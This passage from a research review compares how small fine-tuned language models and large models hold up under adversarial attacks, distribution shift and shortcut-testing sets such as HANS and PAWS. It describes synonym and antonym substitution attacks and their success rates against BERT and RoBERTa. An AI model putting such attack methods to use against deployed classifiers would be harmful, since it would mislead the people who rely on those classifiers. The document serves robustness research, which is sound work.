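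Larger models in the same family didn't always score higher. On the platform's overall adversarial score, which adds a second set of attacks, Llama models rose from 36.2 with 1 billion parameters to 43.9 with 3 billion and 57.5 with 8 billion, while Qwen2.5 fell from 34.0 with 7 billion to 22.8 with 14 billion. The Qwen result is poor evidence that size reduces robustness, because the larger model scored only 23.0% on SST-2, a two-label task where guessing would give 50%. A version of it trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on both SST-2 and RTE. An attack that only confused a model would push it towards guessing, so scores this low more likely come from answers that the grading program couldn't read as one of the permitted words.

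*aiXamine* also has an OOD test, made by rewriting SST-2 sentences in styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English. GPT-4o scored 87.0%, Grok 3 88.9%, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters 86.2%. Some of the errors probably come from the rewriting. One biblical version of a film review mentions "a few touches of the lace of the skirt", which has nothing to do with the original.

A second paper on the platform, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), extended the tests to more than 120 large models. GPT-5 came first overall, but that ranking combines nine areas, including privacy and code security. The paper also reports that one kind of distillation cut a model's robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. It interprets this as a collapse of robustness, but such a low score may again reflect unreadable answers.

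None of these comparisons includes both a task-specific small model and the strongest large models of late 2026. Their newest large-model result on ANLI is ChatGPT's, from 2023. The AdvGLUE gap could be wider now, and the small models' advantage on ANLI may have disappeared.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, compares fine-tuned models with more recent large ones. ConfliBERT, a BERT-type model for text about political conflict, and other fine-tuned models scored higher than Gemini Flash, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, which were up to thousands of times larger and were given instructions but no examples. The guide concludes that, where labelled data exists, adapting a model to the task matters more than its size. This conclusion agrees with BOSS's results on text like the training data, but it doesn't cover text from new sources.

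### Have large models seen the tests?

Leaked test data would favour the large models in these comparisons. RoBERTa finished pretraining in 2019, before AdvGLUE existed, so it cannot have seen the adversarial examples. Large models from 2023 onwards could have, because AdvGLUE's development sets have been public since 2021 and ANLI for longer. The older GLUE data could also help them, because AdvGLUE keeps the original label when it alters a sentence. A model that has memorised the original sentence and its label only has to recognise the altered copy.

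The scores make it unlikely that the models memorised either benchmark in full. A model that had memorised ANLI's answers would score well above 44.7% on round 3, and one that had memorised AdvGLUE's would score well above 50.4% on its MNLI task. Partial leakage is harder to rule out, particularly on RTE, where four of the large models score between 87% and 92%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues admit that choosing recent OOD datasets only partly solves the problem of leakage, because product reviews and medical questions are common online and the model may have trained on very similar text. Yuan and colleagues give the same warning about BOSS, since most of its datasets were public long before the OpenAI models. The exception is AdvCivil, which they made themselves, but it isn't a good check on leakage because a model can score 80% on it by calling everything toxic.

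Rewording the questions is another way to look for memorised answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. They then tested 34 models on about 265,000 paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. The fall could mean that the models remember the original wording or that they handle some phrasings badly. The models reacted to rewording in much the same way on questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which are at least as likely to be in the models' own training data. This is mild evidence against memorisation of the test questions in particular.

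Even when the ranking among large models is stable, leakage can inflate their lead over small ones. If leakage adds five points to every large model's score, their order stays the same, but their lead over a fine-tuned RoBERTa grows by five points.

New test questions avoid leakage but can bring other problems. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduces a benchmark, ArxivRollBench, to estimate how much public tests overstate ability. On the computer science questions in one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.8% and the newer Claude 4 Opus scored 6.5%, with reported uncertainties of 8.0 and 4.5 points. The older model's 19.3-point lead suggests that something besides leakage, perhaps answer format, affects the scores.

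### Using both models

An organisation can use both models and choose between them for each input. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a system that sorts written survey responses into topics with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-based model and passes a response to GPT-3.5 only when the small model's confidence is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is old, but the design would work with any large model.

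The robustness of such a system depends on how well the small model's confidence predicts its errors. In a two-label task like SST-2, the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so that threshold would never send an input to the larger model, and the system would need a higher one. Adversarial inputs are even harder to catch. In the label-smoothing experiments described earlier, ordinary BERT's wrong answers under TextFooler had an average confidence of 78%, so many would never reach the larger model.

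## Why do some tasks resist these methods?

Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with no special regulariser, lose almost no accuracy under some changes of data source, but on other tests even the best models do little better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues studied this variation by collecting the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and testing their 19 models on 101 of those pairs.

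At least seven of the 14 pairings they count as solved are sentiment tests in which a model trained on IMDb or SST-2 is tested on other reviews. Small models are often enough for these tests. DeBERTa-v3-base, with 184 million parameters, scored 91.4% on IMDb and 91.1% on SST-2 after training on IMDb alone. One of the seven barely changes the source, because it pairs SST-2 with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where SST-2's sentences come from. The successes don't extend to all sentiment data. Even the IMDb-trained model with the smallest drop on tweets fell from 89.1% to 81.3%.

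Nearly all the pairings for paraphrase detection and fact-checking remain unsolved. All the pairings for reading comprehension also remain unsolved, since no model both scored above 90 and kept that score on a new source.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at how models that scored at least 85% in-distribution did on challenge sets. The table gives the best score any of these models reached and how far it was below that model's in-distribution score. Scores are accuracy in percent, or F1 for reading comprehension.

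| Task | Challenge set | Best score | Points below ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDb reviews edited to reverse the verdict (C-IMDb) | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | IMDb contrast set, edited reviews only | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| NLI | HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| NLI | HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| NLI | HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| NLI | ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Paraphrase | PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | 42.2 |
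| Reading comprehension | Adversarial SQuAD, harder version | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| Reading comprehension | NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |

These are the best results from models with up to 13 billion parameters, so most small models did worse. The ANLI score is low partly because none of the models were trained on ANLI, unlike the DeBERTa-large model that scored 60.4% on the same round.

Some of the loss in reading comprehension on a new source comes from harder questions. The 6.7-billion-parameter OPT scored 91.8 on SQuAD, the Wikipedia questions it had trained on, and 65.6 on Natural Questions, which come from people's web searches. When it trained on Natural Questions instead, it scored 80.4 on them. So about 11 of the 26 points lost come from harder questions, and about 15 come from training on a different source. On NewsQA, the same model scored only 60.3 even after training on NewsQA, so a score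 of 66.6 from a model trained on SQuAD may be less of a failure than it looks.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right label in the training data for the wrong reason. In MNLI, if the second sentence reuses the words of the first, the label is usually "entailment". HANS tests whether a model relies on this rule. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists" (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*). The rule is right for half of HANS, as Liu, Kumar and colleagues point out, so a model that uses nothing else scores 50%.

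HANS has three parts. In the lexical-overlap part, the second sentence uses words from anywhere in the first. In the subsequence part, it copies an unbroken string of words, as in the example about the manager. In the constituent part, it copies a complete clause, as when "If the clerk laughed, the nurse left" is paired with "The clerk laughed". Gupta and colleagues' summary gives 98.9% as the best score on HANS as a whole, but this must be an error, because the parts are equal in size and the best scores on them average 80.1%.

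PAWS-QQP targets a similar shortcut in QQP, where two questions made of the same words are nearly always duplicates. It pairs "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" with "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which has the same words but is not a duplicate.

Sentiment tasks have fewer misleading cues of this kind. Words like "dull" and "moving" mean much the same in most reviews, so a model that relies on them will usually be right on reviews from a new source too. This is an inference from the scores, since Gupta and colleagues didn't test what the sentiment models relied on.

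### Small edits that keep the answer

Smoothness regularisation should help with edits that don't change the correct answer, but ordinary models already handle many of them. In NLI stress tests, Gupta and colleagues found a best accuracy of 90.6% on unaltered text and between 89.5% and 90.6% on text with spelling errors. A regulariser therefore has little room to improve accuracy on random misspellings, though edits that an attacker has searched for are harder.

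Some edits in the same tests add a phrase that is always true, so the correct answer stays the same. The best accuracy still fell to 83.1% when the phrase increased word overlap, and to 76.8% when it contained a negation. Negation often signals contradiction in MNLI, so the models seem to fail because they rely on a shortcut, not because they are sensitive to small changes in general.

### Small edits that change the answer

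Other small edits change the right answer, so the model should change its answer too. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the right answer hasn't changed, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the right one has. In one of their examples, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates with 92% confidence. After an attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, its confidence that they were duplicates rose to 98%.

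Let $x$ be the original text, $x_s$ a version with synonyms and $x_a$ a version with an antonym. A smoothness method has a problem whenever

$$d(x, x_s) > d(x, x_a)$$

where $d$ is distance in the model's embedding space. Any ball around $x$ that is large enough to contain the synonym version then also contains the antonym version, so a model that is stable throughout the ball will get the antonym version wrong.

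Chen and colleagues measured the effect by training BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with two defences against synonym attacks. SAFER replaces words at random with near neighbours from a list, while A2T trains on substitutions that an attack has found. They then ran a synonym attack and an antonym attack on each model. The antonym attack could change only one word, and it succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. The table gives accuracy and attack success rates in percent.

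| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | Balanced (triplet) | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced (triplet) | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

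SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful, but antonym attacks succeeded more often, by 6 points on BERT and 11 on RoBERTa. These increases are larger than the variation between runs. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because A2T gave a good part of the protection with almost no downside. SAFER's word list may be part of the cause. It is based partly on which words appear in similar contexts, and opposites often do, so some of its "synonyms" may change the meaning. Chen and colleagues didn't check how often this happened.

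After ordinary training, both models were already vulnerable to more than half of the antonym attacks, so most of the obstinacy predates any defence. The true share is somewhat lower because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer.

Chen and colleagues' method, balanced training, moves the model's internal vector for a text closer to the vector for its synonym version and further from the vector for its antonym version. Both attacks were less successful after balanced training than after ordinary training. But the training antonyms were of the same kind as the test antonyms, so this test was the easiest case for the method.

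### Contrast sets

Contrast sets test for both kinds of error by grouping nearly identical inputs, some of which have different answers. The usual score is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every member right. Gupta and colleagues prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with an instruction and eight examples for each dataset. Its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original inputs and was high only on IMDb. Asking the model to reason step by step barely helped.

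Part of the gap arises because consistency requires a model to get every input in a group right. A model that gets 90% of inputs right, with errors scattered at random, will get all of a group of four right only 66% of the time. Scores on the individual edited inputs are easier to compare with ordinary accuracy. The best fine-tuned model scored 95.7% on the edited IMDb reviews. On the contrast set for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it scored only 79.3%, about 10 points below its ID accuracy.

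The IMDb result suggests that small edits which change the answer are not always hard for these models. Turning praise into criticism usually means adding strongly negative words, which a sentiment model already uses to classify reviews. By contrast, an edit to a BoolQ question may change only a date or a name.

### How far does SMART's penalty reach?

None of these experiments tested SMART, and its settings make it doubtful that the antonym result applies to it. SMART lets each number in an embedding move by at most 0.00001. Jiang, He and colleagues don't report the typical distance between word embeddings, but the earlier estimate, based on BERT's random initial weights, was that two different words differ by about 0.028 in each number, or 2,800 times SMART's limit. Pretraining brings related words closer together, but even a synonym 100 times closer would differ by 28 times the limit.

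If the estimate is roughly right, no other real word falls within SMART's box, so the penalty never directly trains the model to treat two words alike, whether they are opposites such as "difference" and "sameness" or true synonyms. Any effect on real edits, good or bad, has to come from smoothness that extends well beyond the box, and Jiang, He and colleagues didn't measure how far it extends. FreeLB's radius of 0.15 to 0.6 is much closer to the distance of a single changed word, about 0.8 by the same estimate, so the risk of obstinacy should be greater there, though this is also an inference.

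Text from a new source is even further away, which helps explain why smoothness methods did so little for accuracy under distribution shift. But distance can't explain which shifts are hard. SST-2's sentences are far outside the box around any full IMDb review, yet the DeBERTa-v3-base trained on IMDb classified them almost as well as it did the reviews. Model size doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since Liu, Kumar and colleagues found that larger models gained effective robustness on sentiment but hardly any on NLI or question answering.

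### Rare counterexamples

The training data better explain why HANS and PAWS resist these methods. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on MNLI and on QQP, with five runs each. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
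| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Stronger pretrained models did much better on HANS, but not on PAWS. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to rare training examples that contradict the shortcut. MNLI has 727 pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't entail it, about one example in 540. QQP has 247 pairs with identical words but different meanings, about one in 1,470.

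To test the idea, they removed MNLI's non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. With 6.4% of the data removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random didn't have this effect. Pretraining had helped the models learn from a few counterexamples, but it didn't help once those were removed.

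Results on the three parts of HANS fit this account. Tu and colleagues found that 85% of MNLI's 727 counterexamples are of the lexical-overlap type, which leaves about 110 for the other two types together. Gupta and colleagues' best models solved the lexical-overlap part of HANS, but the best scores on the other two parts were about 70%.

PAWS examples are harder to learn, as well as rarer in the training data. Their sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have a more complex structure. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS it rose slowly and barely reached 90%.

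Training BERT-base on two large NLI datasets and HANS at the same time as QQP raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain depended on counterexamples already in QQP. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of them, about 0.06% of the QQP training set, accuracy fell to 38.2%. When they removed 228 random QQP examples instead, it was still 44.3%.

Models also need time to learn these examples. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. SMART's published settings allow at most six passes. Because SMART is designed to prevent overfitting, it might also slow a model's learning from a few hundred unusual examples, which would make the model worse at avoiding shortcuts. Jiang, He and colleagues didn't run SMART on HANS or PAWS, so the published results don't show whether this happens.

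### Replacing the training data

If rare counterexamples matter this much, a dataset with more of them should help without any regulariser. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built one from MNLI in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa-large on MNLI and pick the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training.
2. For each of these, find four similar examples with the same label, show all five to GPT-3, and have it write new ones on the same pattern.
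3. Keep the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most.
4. Have two people label each example, and let them reword it or throw it out.

They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train new copies of RoBERTa-large on different data. The third column gives figures for the copy trained on a set the same size as MNLI, in which WANLI examples replace about a quarter of MNLI's.

| Test | MNLI (393,000) | MNLI and ANLI (556,000) | MNLI, part replaced (393,000) | WANLI alone (103,000) |
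|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1 | 77.9 | 83.1 | 89.3 |
| ANLI | 32.4 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 41.1 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 62.4 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The WANLI model, trained on about a quarter as much data, beat the MNLI model on every test here, including by 11 points on HANS. Adding MNLI's easier examples back in lowered the WANLI model's scores. Adding ANLI's adversarial examples to MNLI greatly improved accuracy on ANLI but did not improve it on HANS. The content of the new examples seems to matter more than their difficulty or number.

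The ANLI row allows a rough comparison with the regularisers. In the InfoBERT experiments described earlier, FreeLB and InfoBERT added 1 to 3 points when RoBERTa-large had trained only on SNLI and MNLI. Switching from MNLI to WANLI added 8.7 points. Some of that gain may come from RoBERTa's role in making both datasets, because WANLI's examples are ones it was unsure about, and the people who wrote ANLI's later rounds were trying to fool it.

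Gupta and colleagues also trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI. They emphasise that it lost less accuracy on several challenge sets than models trained on older data. But its ID accuracy was only 78.3%, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its challenge-set scores are more informative than the size of the drop. The table compares those scores with the best from any model trained on the older NLI datasets.

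| Challenge set | Best with older data | T5-11B with WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 97.8 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, edited to change the answer | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| SNLI, hard examples | 85.5 | 74.1 |
| MNLI, hard examples | 88.4 | 79.3 |

Training on the better data in WANLI almost completely removed one shortcut, and the model did far better on the subsequence part of HANS. It also did somewhat better on the constituent part and on ANLI, but it was 7 to 11 points less accurate on the sets made from SNLI and MNLI. Those sets come from the same sources as the older training data, so they also involve a change of source for the WANLI model.

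### Testing data and training method together

These studies change either the data or the training method, so they can't show how the two interact. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varies both. It trains Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contain a misleading pattern. It compares ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers (SFT) with DPO and KTO, which learn from judgements of good and bad answers.

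On one instruction-following task, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered DPO's average accuracy from 40.1% to 37.1%. With the share fixed at 90%, average accuracy was 32.9% for SFT, 37.1% for DPO and 39.9% for KTO. The choice of method therefore affected accuracy on this task more than the data did, although the HANS experiments might suggest the opposite. Each average covers only three models, and scores varied between them. With KTO, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.0%. On a second instruction task, nearly every score was close to zero regardless of the data or method.

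None of the three methods is a smoothness regulariser, and even the smallest Llama is too big to count as a small model here. Researchers could apply the same design to RoBERTa by training it on MNLI with and without SMART, and with and without the 727 counterexamples, then testing all four versions on HANS. If SMART helps a model learn from rare examples, it should raise HANS scores only when the counterexamples are included. If it slows that learning, it should lower scores only when they are included.
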